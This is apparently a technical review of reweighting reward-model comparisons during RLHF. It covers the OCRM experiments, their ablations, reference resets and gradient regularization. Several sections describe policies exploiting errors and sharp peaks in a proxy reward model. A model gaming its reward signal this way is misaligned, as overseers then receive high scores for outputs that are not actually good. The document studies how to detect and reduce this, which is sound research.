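These examples are evidence against using the ideal policy as the sole target, even if a developer could compute it. A policy that is optimal under the true reward rarely writes poor answers, so importance weights based on it would barely penalize a reward model for overrating them. A target tilted toward responses that the proxy scores highly covers overrated responses but misses underrated ones. A mixture of the two targets would cover both, although a developer can compute only the proxy-tilted one.

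Developers who can collect new comparisons can draw the two responses in a pair from different distributions. *PILAF* (2025) samples from two variants of the current policy, one tilted by exp(r) towards higher-reward responses and the other by exp(−r) towards lower-reward ones. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends generating more responses that lie between those the reward model will have to compare. Reweighting can imitate these designs only with pairs already in the dataset.

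### A model of learning under tilted weights

Higuchi and colleagues study the tilted target in a setting simple enough for proofs. An input x, which stands for a prompt and response together, is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. Its true reward is

r*(x) = g(θ · x),

where θ is a hidden direction and g is a polynomial with an upper limit. This is called a Gaussian single-index model, because the reward depends on the input only through the single number θ · x. The observed label y is the true reward plus noise drawn evenly from a fixed interval.

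A two-layer network first has to find θ, using the weights exp(y/β₁), where β₁ is the temperature for learning features. These weights introduce powers of the reward, which can greatly speed up the search. For example, with g(u) = −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3), the number of steps grows roughly as d³ in ordinary training and as β₁² · d in weighted training. For d = 1,000, the factor that depends on d falls from a billion to a thousand.

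The temperature β₁ can't be too low, but Higuchi and colleagues prove that its lower limit doesn't grow with the dimension d. Earlier theory required the temperature to rise with d, which would have made the weights nearly equal and removed most of their benefit.

The network then keeps its learned directions fixed and fits only its output layer, using new examples and a second temperature, β₂. The same β₂ determines the final policy, which is the source tilted by exp(fitted reward/β₂). It can be lower than β₁, since stronger optimization is safer once the network has found the right features. Higuchi and colleagues compare two kinds of weight for this stage:

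- exp(y/β₂), from the observed labels
- exp(r₀(x)/β₂), from a frozen surrogate reward r₀, which is the network before its output layer has been fitted.

Weights based on the label y favour examples whose labels were raised by noise. In this model, that only adds a constant to the fitted reward, which doesn't affect the policy. Preference data have no counterpart to y, because a comparison doesn't give either response a reward of its own, so RLHF resembles the surrogate version.

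The proofs bound how much true reward the final policy loses compared with an ideal tilted policy. Part of the loss comes from using a different temperature from the ideal policy's, and part from restricting the analysis to inputs within a fixed radius. The rest comes from errors in the fitted reward, and the bound on this part grows as β₂ falls. The next table shows how halving β₂ changes the two terms in that bound, assuming an ordinary rounded peak in the true reward and a surrogate whose features span 10 dimensions. It holds constant a further factor for how well the weighted data cover the policies between the ideal and the learned one.

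| Weights | Error from the network's limits | Error from limited data | Extra data needed to offset the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed labels | × 3.4 | × 2.6 | × 45 |
| Surrogate with one rounded peak | × 11 | × 4.8 | × 512 |
| Surrogate, worst case | × 64 | × 11 | × 16,000 |

The guaranteed error stays within a given tolerance only at temperatures above some level. An imperfect surrogate raises that level because the guaranteed error then includes an additional factor equal to the surrogate's largest importance weight. As β₂ falls, the weights concentrate on a small region around the surrogate's peak, whether or not the true reward is high there.

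The surrogate isn't always at a disadvantage. If all its features pointed in the direction θ, its terms would grow more slowly than those for label weights, which also include the effect of noise in the labels. But the proof guarantees only that a constant fraction of the network's neurons align with θ, and the others add irrelevant dimensions. The comparison is also between upper limits on the error, and actual errors could be much smaller.

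The setting leaves out much of RLHF. It uses numerical inputs and direct reward labels, and it assumes exact policy optimization and a frozen surrogate. Higuchi and colleagues say their argument extends to weights updated in blocks, but they state the result for a single block. Their analysis therefore shows how one faulty set of weights affects one fit, but not whether repeated rounds of reweighting and policy training would correct the fault or reinforce it.

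### A precedent from advertising

Advertising platforms face a related problem when they compare new rules for choosing ads using records from the old rule. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict clicks, then used it to estimate how each candidate rule would perform on past users. They aimed it at an equal mixture of the candidates. If p₀ is the distribution of user–ad combinations in the records and pⱼ the distribution under candidate j, the weight is

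(1/N) · Σⱼ pⱼ/p₀, capped at a fixed maximum.

The platform didn't record the probability of showing each ad, so a classifier estimated the ratios by learning which rule had produced each combination.

Malmir and colleagues first tested this in a simulator with 10,000 users and 1,000 ads. They ran 350 trials, each with up to six candidates, and capped the weights at 100. The table shows how often each method picked the best candidate and, in brackets, the average error in the candidates' estimated values. Overlap is a candidate's effective sample size, calculated from its exact weights, as a share of the data.

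| Overlap | No weights | Mixture weights | Separate reward model for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 67% (7.2%) | 81% (2.7%) | 75% (3.6%) |
| 40–70% | 87% (2.6%) | 91% (1.9%) | 83% (2.8%) |
| 70% or more | 96% (1.6%) | 98% (1.9%) | 90% (2.3%) |

Mixture weights helped most where overlap was low. They also did better than training a separate reward model for each candidate, even though each separate model had a more specific target. One likely reason is that a shared model makes similar errors for all the candidates, and these partly cancel when the candidates are ranked. Capping the weights at 10, 20 or 100 gave nearly the same value errors. At low overlap, a cap of 1, which removes all extra weight, performed much like using no weights.

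The results on real traffic were less clear. With five candidates and weights capped at 20, the mixture-weighted model picked the best candidate in 20 of 50 random subsamples, compared with 18 for the unweighted model, 12 for the separate models and an expected 10 for guessing. The average value error fell from 14.1 to 11.6 per cent. The top two candidates were so close that their estimated order reversed in 24 of 50 subsamples, so the difference between 20 and 18 is weak evidence of an improvement.

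Malmir and colleagues also propose a check for when to trust such estimates. For each candidate, they calculate the share of choices that the old rule would rarely have made, and they recommend a live test if twice the largest share exceeds the acceptable loss. In the simulator, this share averaged 43 per cent at low overlap. With values between 0 and 1, the check would therefore allow for a loss of at least 0.86, while the actual loss with mixture weights averaged 0.0014. The check is very cautious, but RLHF developers could use a similar measure to detect when the old comparisons barely cover the current policy.

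The advertising task was easier than reward modelling for a language model in two important ways. Even its hardest simulated setting had 25 per cent overlap. Under the normal model, preference pairs reach that level only if the policy has moved less than 0.35 nats per response. The candidates were also fixed before the reward model was trained, so they could not change to exploit its errors.

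## What happened when a reward model was reweighted during RLHF?

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama built the pair weight into a complete RLHF pipeline, which they call off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM). They posted the paper in July 2025, and the Conference on Language Modeling accepted it that year. Theirs is still the main experiment in which a separate reward model's comparisons are reweighted as the language model changes during training.

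### The training loop

Labelling happens only once. The developer fine-tunes a language model, draws two responses to each prompt from it, and collects a preference for each pair. Training then runs in m stages. Stage i starts with policy πᵢ, and π₁ is the fine-tuned model that wrote the comparisons. In each stage, the developer does the following:

1. Compute the weight of every old pair from the probabilities under πᵢ and π₁.
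2. Train a reward model on all the pairs with these weights.
3. Train the policy with PPO against this reward model until it has generated k responses, with a KL penalty for moving away from πᵢ.
4. Reset PPO's value network and optimizer, and start the next stage from the new policy.

In the first stage the policy is still the source policy, so every weight is 1 and the reward model is trained as usual. A run with m = 2 therefore includes one reweighted reward model, and a run with m = 3 includes two.

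The value network predicts how much reward the policy will get, and PPO raises the probability of responses that earn more than predicted. When the reward model changes, the value network's predictions no longer apply, and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients are out of date.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. If reweighting has made the reward model accurate near πᵢ, the reference policy should move there. But if reweighting has barely improved its accuracy there, moving the reference just loosens the constraint.

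### A test in two dimensions

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy task with a single prompt, where a response is a point in a square with coordinates from −1.5 to 1.5. They give the true reward of a point a = (a₁, a₂) as

| ‖a‖ − 0.7 | + sin(4πa₁) + sin(6πa₂).

The two sine waves complete six cycles across the square in one direction and nine in the other, which makes about 54 peaks. The reward model has one hidden layer of four units and 17 parameters, so it is certainly misspecified.

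With ordinary PPO, the reward model quickly became less accurate on the policy's responses, and the true reward rose and then fell. OCRM retrained the reward model after every 200,000 responses, using the exact weights without tempering. Each new reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

Exact weights are manageable here because the policy can't move far in two dimensions. The source policy is a normal distribution around the centre of the square, with a variance of 0.7 in each direction. If training narrows the policy to a standard deviation of 0.3 and moves its centre by one unit, the policy is 1.9 nats from the source, ignoring the edges of the square, and 1.3 per cent of the comparisons effectively remain. With 100,000 comparisons, that would leave about 1,300 to fit 17 parameters. The toy task therefore tests a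 much stronger correction than the language experiments, where the researchers used a tempering exponent of 0.001.

### The language experiments

In one task, the models summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In the other, they answered chatbot requests from AlpacaFarm, with the longest examples removed. The fine-tuned model wrote 278,496 pairs of responses. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, scored the responses and labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred.

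The policies were three sizes of Pythia and one of Qwen 2.5. Each reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, except for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, which used a 1-billion-parameter reward model to save memory. That policy was also trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network.

OCRM retrained its reward model after every 100,000 responses. On summarization, ordinary PPO and OCRM with m = 3 both trained on 300,000 responses, and OCRM with m = 2 trained on 200,000. The table shows how often the gold model scored the final policy's response above the dataset's reference response. WPO is weighted preference optimization, the variant of DPO mentioned earlier.

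| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Pythia 6.9B, summaries | Pythia 1B, chatbot | Qwen 1.5B, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
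| OCRM, m = 2 | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| OCRM, m = 3 | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

The first column is the most reliable because it averages three random seeds, each with its own fine-tuned model and comparisons. The standard deviation between seeds was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM with m = 3, so the gain of 10.7 points is nearly six standard errors. The gain for Qwen on summarization is also large, since the share of comparisons that the policy failed to win fell from 19.5 to 10.4 per cent.

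All the other columns come from a single seed. If those runs vary as much as the ones in the first column, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 3 points. In that case, the gains over PPO on the chatbot task, 3.2 points for Pythia and 3.4 for Qwen with m = 3, could be due to chance, although both models improved. For Pythia, the third stage slightly lowered the win rate.

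OCRM's largest gain over PPO, 28.1 points on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, owes much to a weak baseline. PPO's win rate there was only 47.3 per cent, far lower than on the smaller Pythia. DPO and WPO both did better on this model than OCRM with m = 2, and OCRM led only with m = 3. On the largest Pythia, OCRM led GRPO by 14.9 points but WPO by only 8.3. DPO and WPO trained on only 100,000 comparisons for summarization, which helped them because longer training made them worse.

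Ackermann and colleagues also compared OCRM with RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on the policy's new responses and automatically prefers answers that agree in meaning with many of the others. In their implementation, RLP-SPG did worse than PPO in three of the four settings and worse than OCRM in all four.

### A different judge

The Skywork model was used both to label the training data and to judge the results, so the gains might have been specific to that model. Ackermann and colleagues therefore repeated the summarization experiment on Pythia 1B with GPT-4.1 nano in both roles. The win rate was 30.1 per cent after fine-tuning and 57.0 per cent after PPO. OCRM raised it to 62.9 per cent with m = 2 and 70.4 per cent with m = 3. GPT-4.1 nano had a slight bias towards whichever summary came first, so the researchers showed it each evaluation pair in both orders and counted inconsistent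 answers as ties.

The gain of 13.4 points makes it unlikely that a quirk of the Skywork model explains the results. But the labeller was again the judge, and no humans rated the summaries in either experiment.

Beating the reference response is also not always a high standard. For one Reddit post in the paper, about a dog that has probably eaten some chocolate, the gold model scored the reference summary at −12.7, lower than PPO's summary (−9.43) and OCRM's (−7.06).

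### Data, retraining interval and cost

Ackermann and colleagues ran the remaining experiments with one seed each, mostly on summarization with Pythia 1B. They first varied the number of comparisons from 25,000 to 200,000. OCRM with m = 2 gradually got worse with fewer comparisons but still outperformed PPO, while DPO and WPO did best with little data. This is weak evidence that reweighting works on small datasets, because the tempered weights were almost equal.

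The researchers tried retraining intervals of 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 responses. Longer intervals gave both a higher final gold score and a higher score at the same KL divergence, which is surprising because frequent retraining should keep the weights closer to the current policy. The researchers suggest that the value network is responsible, because it predicts poorly for about the first 20,000 responses after each reset. With an interval of 10,000, PPO would never have a well-trained value network.

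OCRM's win rate rose with each added stage, though the fifth added only half a point. PPO won 59.7 per cent of comparisons, while OCRM won 68.6 per cent with two stages, 71.7 with three, 74.4 with four and 74.9 with five. The five-stage run also had more policy training, with 100,000 responses per stage for a total of 500,000, compared with the 300,000 PPO received in the main comparison.

On eight A100 GPUs, PPO took 549 minutes in total and OCRM with m = 3 took 653, only 19 per cent more. Generating responses takes most of the time in both cases. By the same figures, a run with m = 2 takes 432 minutes, less than the full PPO run, and it had a higher win rate than PPO in every column of the table. Retraining every 10,000 responses over a run of 300,000 would add far more time, because the 29 retrainings would take about 25 hours at 52 minutes each.

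OCRM slightly reduced the variety of the answers. For each of 256 chatbot prompts, the researchers drew 20 answers from each trained Qwen model and grouped those with the same meaning. The average number of groups per prompt was 11.90 for PPO, 11.72 for OCRM with m = 2 and 11.31 with m = 3.

### Did the reward model become more accurate?

Reweighting should make the reward model better at ranking the current policy's responses, which should then produce a better policy. Proxy–gold agreement on pairs from the current policy tests whether the ranking improved, while the final policy's win rate or gold score measures the combined result of both steps.

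Ackermann and colleagues report agreement only for the two-dimensional task. For language models, they report measures of the policy, including its win rate, gold score and KL divergence. Their claim that OCRM produces a more accurate reward model therefore has direct support only in the two-dimensional task. For language models, they infer it from better policies, which could have improved for other reasons, such as the moving KL reference.

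A reward model with higher agreement can still produce a worse policy. Suppose a policy can write four responses with gold scores of 0, 1, 2 and 10. One reward model swaps the best two but otherwise ranks them correctly, so it gets five of the six pairs right. Another puts the best response first but reverses the other three, so it gets only three pairs right. A policy fully optimized against the first model gets a gold score of 2, while one fully optimized against the second gets 10.

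Agreement also depends on how much the policy's responses differ in gold score. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, both normally distributed. If the gold scores of the policy's responses also have a standard deviation of 1, the proxy and gold models agree on 75 per cent of pairs. If training narrows that spread to 0.3, agreement falls to 59 per cent, even though the proxy is as noisy as before.

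This may explain part of the drop in accuracy under PPO in the two-dimensional task, but it can't explain the improvement after retraining, because both reward models are compared under the same policy at that point. The same check would be easy to run for language models, since the gold model labels new pairs automatically. With 10,000 pairs from the current policy, the standard error of the agreement rate would be about half a percentage point.

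A reward model can become more accurate on the policy's responses without changing, if the policy shifts to responses on which the model makes fewer mistakes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that policies often exploit sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the response greatly changes the score. If the true reward changes only gradually, the proxy must be wrong at these peaks.

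They prove a bound on the resulting error. Suppose the proxy's scores for two similar responses differ by more than K, while their true rewards differ by at most a smaller amount B. If pairs like this make up a share P of the policy's pairs, the proxy's loss exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

2 · [σ(K) − σ(B)]² · P, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With K = 2, B = 0.5 and P = 10 per cent, the excess is at least 0.013. The full argument links flat regions of policy training to fewer such pairs. It assumes a normally distributed policy over continuous responses, so it applies to text only by analogy.

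In their summarization experiments, however, reference resets led the policy to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. OCRM resets the reference at every stage, so higher agreement at the end of a run would not by itself show that the weights had worked. A fair test would compare a weighted and an unweighted reward model on responses from the same policy.

### Later tests and related methods

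No independent team appears to have published a replication of OCRM. The closest work is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three OCRM authors. They compared OCRM with a new method, SignCert-PO, on summarization with Pythia 1B. Their baseline was Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Method | Win rate by the gold model |
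|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% ± 5.4 |
| Dr.GRPO with OCRM | 57.6% (one seed) |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% ± 2.0 |
| SignCert-PO with OCRM | 62.3% |

SignCert-PO reweights responses during policy training and leaves the reward model unchanged. GRPO methods make a response more likely if its reward is above the average for its prompt, and less likely if it is below. SignCert-PO computes how far the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the response to the other side of the average. It then multiplies the response's update by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is that distance and ε sets the strength of the correction. With ε = 0.1, a response with Δ = 0.5 keeps 80 per cent of its update and one with Δ = 0.125 keeps 20 per cent. The update changes direction if Δ is below 0.1.

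Adding OCRM to Dr.GRPO gained 36.6 points, much more than any gain in the 2025 paper. But Dr.GRPO alone scored much lower than the 62.9 per cent that PPO reached in that paper on the same task and model size, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Adding OCRM to SignCert-PO gained only 2.3 points, about as much as SignCert-PO's results varied between seeds. Ono and colleagues also describe OCRM as retraining the reward model on responses from the current policy, whereas the original method reweights old responses, so it's unclear whether they tested the same procedure.

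Two other methods from 2026 also weight preference pairs, but to stop the reward model from relying on superficial features. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response without changing its meaning and measures how much the reward model's preference shifts. It then gives less weight in the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs whose preference shifts easily.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving each training pair more weight would affect the loss on each part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. It then uses these estimates to choose a weight for every pair that should produce the desired changes in loss, and retrains the reward model with those weights. Neither method accounts for how likely the policy is to write the responses. The second method could in principle be adapted to the current policy, but it would need some labelled pairs from that policy in place of the benchmark.

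Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead adapt the reward model without importance weights. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, they feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and update its last layers throughout policy training. The win rate was 6.3 points higher on TL;DR and 5.2 to 8.0 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, than with the same reinforcement learning algorithm without these changes.

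Their method trains on the current policy's responses but has no new human judgements. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the response it scored highest over the one it scored lowest. If the reward model has overrated an exploit, this step can reinforce the mistake. OCRM instead uses labels from outside the reward model, but its responses are old.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on labelled pairs from one domain and unlabelled text from another. The model learns to rank the labelled pairs correctly while making its internal representations of the two domains hard to tell apart. In transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, this method raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 66.1 per cent, as high as training on labelled pairs in those languages.

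The method did less well when the task itself changed. The researchers trained on ratings of short arguments and tested on long essays. The method raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.508 to 0.556. A simpler method that also trained the model to imitate the preferred responses reached 0.562, and training on labelled essays reached 0.855.

Wu and Choudhury measured reward model accuracy, which OCRM's language results don't include, but in these experiments they didn't train a policy against the adapted reward models. In RLHF, their training method might remove an exploit from the reward model's representation, because the exploit is one of the features that distinguish the current policy's responses from the old ones. The reward model would then be unable to reward the exploit, but also unable to penalize it.

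## How much of the measured gain comes from the weights?

At each new stage of OCRM, the developer trains a new reward model, weights the comparisons used to train it, moves the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy, and restarts PPO's value network and optimizer. Ordinary PPO does none of this, so OCRM's lead over PPO combines the effects of all four changes. Moving the reference probably accounts for much of that lead, and nobody has isolated the weights' contribution.

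### Testing the other changes separately

Ackermann and colleagues tested two of the changes on summarization with Pythia 1B, using one seed. "PPO + Reset" restarts the value network and optimizer but keeps the first reward model and the original reference policy. "PPO + New KL" also keeps the first reward model, but computes the KL penalty against a more recent policy.

| Changes to ordinary PPO | Gold score | Win rate | Points above PPO |
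|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8.62 | 59.6% | – |
| Value network and optimizer restarted | −8.41 | 60.0% | 0.4 |
| KL reference moved | −7.71 | 67.5% | 7.9 |
| Full OCRM with two stages | −7.56 | 68.6% | 9.0 |
| Full OCRM with three stages | −7.28 | 71.7% | 12.1 |

OCRM with m = 2 is 9.0 points ahead of PPO. Moving the reference gained 7.9 of those points, or 88 per cent, and the new reward model and its weights together added about one point. Measured by gold scores, moving the reference accounts for a similar share, 86 per cent.

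The paper doesn't state how long the New KL run lasted or how often it moved the reference. The right comparison is OCRM with m = 2 if the run trained on 200,000 responses and moved the reference once, or m = 3 if it trained on 300,000 and moved the reference twice. The m = 3 comparison leaves 4.2 of 12.1 points unexplained, or about a third.

Even that third may not come from the weights, because no run retrained the reward model without them. Retraining without weights could also help, since two models trained on the same comparisons in a different order make partly different mistakes. The policy has exploited the first model's mistakes for a whole stage, and an unweighted replacement would stop rewarding some of those exploits.

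A difference of 1.1 points is also too small to interpret. In the main experiment, win rates had a standard deviation across seeds of 2.7 points for PPO and 2.9 for OCRM with m = 2. Much of this variation is shared, because both methods start from the same fine-tuned model and comparisons. The single-seed experiments include two pairs of win rates for PPO and OCRM: 59.6 and 68.6 per cent, and 64.4 and 74.4 per cent. These may be two of the main experiment's three seeds, since they are consistent with its averages and standard deviations. If so, OCRM's gains on the three seeds were 9.0, 10.0 and about 6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.8.

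### Stronger weights did not help more

If the weights caused the gain, making them stronger should change the result. The next table shows OCRM with m = 2 and four tempering exponents, again with one seed. The last column gives the share of the total weight that falls on the more heavily weighted half of the comparisons, calculated by applying the normal model to a policy 40 nats from the source.

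| Exponent η | Win rate | Gold score | Weight on the heavier half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74.3% | −6.88 | 50.5% |
| 0.003 | 70.0% | −7.36 | 51.5% |
| 0.01 | 74.3% | −6.87 | 55% |
| 0.03 | 72.2% | −7.12 | 65% |
| PPO, no retraining | 64.4% | −7.92 | – |

The win rates show no trend as the exponent grows thirtyfold. The largest gap, 4.3 points, is between exponents of 0.001 and 0.003, both of which leave the weights almost equal. This gap is probably ordinary variation between runs, since a tiny change early in reinforcement learning can lead to a noticeably different policy.

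Ackermann and colleagues point out that every exponent they tested outperformed PPO, but this would also happen if the weights contributed nothing and the other changes produced the whole gain. An exponent of zero would have been a true equal-weights control, and 0.001 comes very close. The two strongest settings did no better than the 0.001 run.

These results don't rule out a benefit from a stronger correction. The highest exponent tested on language models was 0.03, which leaves most of the shift uncorrected.

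### Resetting the reference without reweighting

Moving the reference is also a separate method, called a reference reset, which periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses it in long training runs on reasoning tasks, where the KL term can grow until it dominates the loss and the policy hardly changes.

In their 2026 paper on gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues applied resets to the summarization task from the OCRM experiments, with the same gold model and number of comparisons. They trained each reward model only once, without importance weights. The table shows their results beside those of the 2025 paper.

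| Model | PPO (2025) | OCRM, m = 3 (2025) | GRPO (2026) | GRPO with resets (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On the smaller Pythia, resets alone gained 15.9 points and ended 4.5 points above OCRM. On the larger one, the two methods scored almost the same. A developer could therefore have done about as well as OCRM or better on both models without reweighting anything.

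On Qwen, by contrast, resets slightly lowered the win rate, while OCRM raised it by 9.1 points over PPO and finished 7.6 points above GRPO with resets. Something other than the moved reference may have helped OCRM on this model. It could be the weights, the new reward model, or an interaction with PPO.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the two papers used different algorithms and training schedules. The 2026 runs used Dr.GRPO, which has no value network to restart. The researchers tuned the KL penalty separately for GRPO with and without resets, but didn't tune it for OCRM. They normally reset the reference every 200 training steps, which allows seven resets in a 1,500-step run. OCRM with m = 3 moves the reference twice. If the 2026 batch size of 256 counts responses, 1,500 steps use 384,000 responses, compared with OCRM's 300,000.

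The measured gain also depends on the baseline. On the larger Pythia, OCRM finished 28.1 points above PPO, whose KL penalty the researchers hadn't tuned for that model. It finished only 6.9 points above the tuned GRPO run without resets that Ackermann and colleagues reported in 2026.

### Is a reset just a weaker KL penalty?

A reset lets the policy move further from the source, as a weaker penalty would. Suppose the reward model stays fixed and each stage reaches its exact optimum. The first stage multiplies the source's probabilities by exp(score/λ), and the second multiplies the result by the same factor again. After k stages the policy is proportional to

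π₀(y | x) · exp(k · score/λ),

which is also the optimum of a single stage with a penalty of λ/k. With OCRM's λ of 0.05, two stages would have the same end point as ordinary PPO with λ = 0.025 if the reward model didn't change.

Part of OCRM's lead over PPO comes from an unnecessarily strong penalty in the baseline. After their main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues found that PPO reached a higher gold score with λ = 0.03 than with the 0.05 they had used. But PPO still scored lower than OCRM at every penalty strength they tried.

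In their 2026 experiments, Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with weaker penalties more directly, on Pythia 1B. No fixed penalty matched the gold scores they obtained with resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to λ/k in stage k, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as with resets. This schedule did better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets.

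In another comparison, a run with resets at λ = 0.3 reached about the same proxy score after 1,200 steps as a run without resets at λ = 0.06, roughly as the formula predicts. But the run with resets produced much better summaries, as measured by gold score.

### Flat regions and a frozen reward model

Ackermann and colleagues attribute this difference to the route the policy takes. A policy is in a sharp region if a small change to its parameters greatly lowers its proxy score, and in a flat region if the score hardly changes. They argue that sharp peaks in the proxy score are often errors in the reward model. Stochastic gradient descent is known to drift towards flat regions if it runs long enough, and each reset then makes such a region the new starting point.

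To test this, they followed Pythia 1B through a GRPO run with resets. They measured sharpness by applying 32 random changes to the policy's parameters and recording the largest drop in the proxy score. They also sampled new pairs of responses from the policy, labelled them with the gold model, and calculated the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on them.

After each reset, the proxy score rose quickly and the policy gradient became large. Once the score levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss fell with it. The reward model was frozen, so the loss must have fallen because the policy's responses changed. The policy then started the next stage in a region where the same reward model had a lower loss.

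Bradley–Terry loss can fall without the rankings improving. Suppose the reward model ranks 40 per cent of pairs wrongly. The average loss is 1.62 if the two scores in each pair differ by 4, but only 0.71 if they differ by 1. In flat regions, similar responses get similar scores, so some of the fall in loss may reflect smaller score gaps. Smaller gaps are still useful, because wrong rankings then push the policy less strongly in the wrong direction.

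The effect of the time between resets also supports this explanation. In the 2026 experiments, Ackermann and colleagues found that longer intervals gave higher gold scores at a given KL divergence. Longer intervals had also helped OCRM, but the suspected reason was PPO's restarted value network, which can't explain the result with GRPO because GRPO has no value network. Both findings would make sense if the policy needs time to settle before the reference moves. Shorter intervals, which keep the weights closer to the current policy, seemed to help OCRM only at the beginning of training, and even that advantage could have come from moving the reference sooner.

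The same paper also regularizes the gradient directly. Its training objective is

average proxy score − γ × (size of the policy gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the regularization. To estimate the effect of the second term, the software computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. With strong regularization, the frozen reward model's loss on responses from a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters fell below its value at the start of training. The researchers did not see this with resets or a KL penalty.

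Direct regularization also won on the AlpacaFarm chatbot task, where GPT-4.1 nano labelled the comparisons and judged the results. The table shows win rates for three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

For the two larger models, resets were no better than a tuned KL penalty. OCRM's gains were also small on the chatbot task, which fits the idea that resets produced much of OCRM's gain on summarization.

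Flatness probably doesn't fully explain why resets work. In smaller summarization tests with Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues reached at most 58.4 per cent by regularizing the gradient directly, compared with 62.2 per cent for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1 per cent for resets. These tests may have been shorter, but direct regularization should have come closer to resets if flatness alone produced their benefit. Resets also did little for DPO, changing win rates by between −1.4 and +1.8 points on four models. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

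### Moving the policy or correcting the reward model

Reweighting is meant to make the reward model accurate on the outputs the policy currently produces. Resets and gradient regularization don't change the reward model, but steer the policy toward outputs that the reward model already scores more accurately. A better final policy is therefore weak evidence that OCRM improved its reward model.

Steering the policy also needs neither the old comparisons nor the source policy's probabilities, and it would avoid the 104 minutes that OCRM with m = 3 takes for weights and retraining. But it relies on the frozen reward model being accurate in some region the policy can reach. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could favour flat regions where the reward model is wrong. Resets also seem to depend on a good reward model. When they repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot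 experiment with three different fine-tuned models and reward models, resets did best of the three methods with the most accurate reward model and worst with the other two.

Correcting the reward model has limits, even with new data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on examples of exploits that a policy had found during training. The retrained model was about as accurate on the test set as the original. When a policy was trained against it, the policy's scores on MindEval, a separate benchmark, rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the exploits differed from those found with the original model. The retraining used responses that contained the exploits, while reweighting uses only the old responses, where exploits may be rare or missing.

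### The case for the weights

Ackermann and colleagues have several reasons for crediting the weights with part of the gain. Neither of their ablations matched the full method, and PPO didn't match it with any KL penalty they tried. In the two-dimensional task, where they used exact weights, each retrained reward model was visibly more accurate near the current policy. The theory also predicts this improvement for a misspecified reward model with enough data.

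The Qwen summarization result is the best evidence from language models that OCRM does more than reset the reference. The gain from a third stage is also consistent with the correction helping, because that stage is the first to use weights from a policy trained on a reweighted reward model. But resetting the reference again would also explain that gain.

The strongest evidence that the weights help comes from a setting where they were strong. But in the main language experiments, the exponent of 0.001 moved only about half a percentage point of the total weight from one half of the comparisons to the other. Such a small shift could hardly explain gains of around 10 points, so the weights probably contributed little to the published language results. It is still unknown whether stronger weights could contribute more.

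### The missing controls

The most important missing experiment is a run of OCRM with every weight set to 1. This run would still retrain the reward model, move the reference and restart the value network on the usual schedule, so any difference between it and standard OCRM would come from the weights. Nobody appears to have published this control.

A related control would shuffle the weights among the comparisons. The weights would be just as uneven but would no longer favour responses that the current policy is likely to write. Long responses tend to have more extreme weights, so it would be best to shuffle only among comparisons whose responses have similar lengths. Otherwise, a difference in results between real and shuffled weights might be due only to length.

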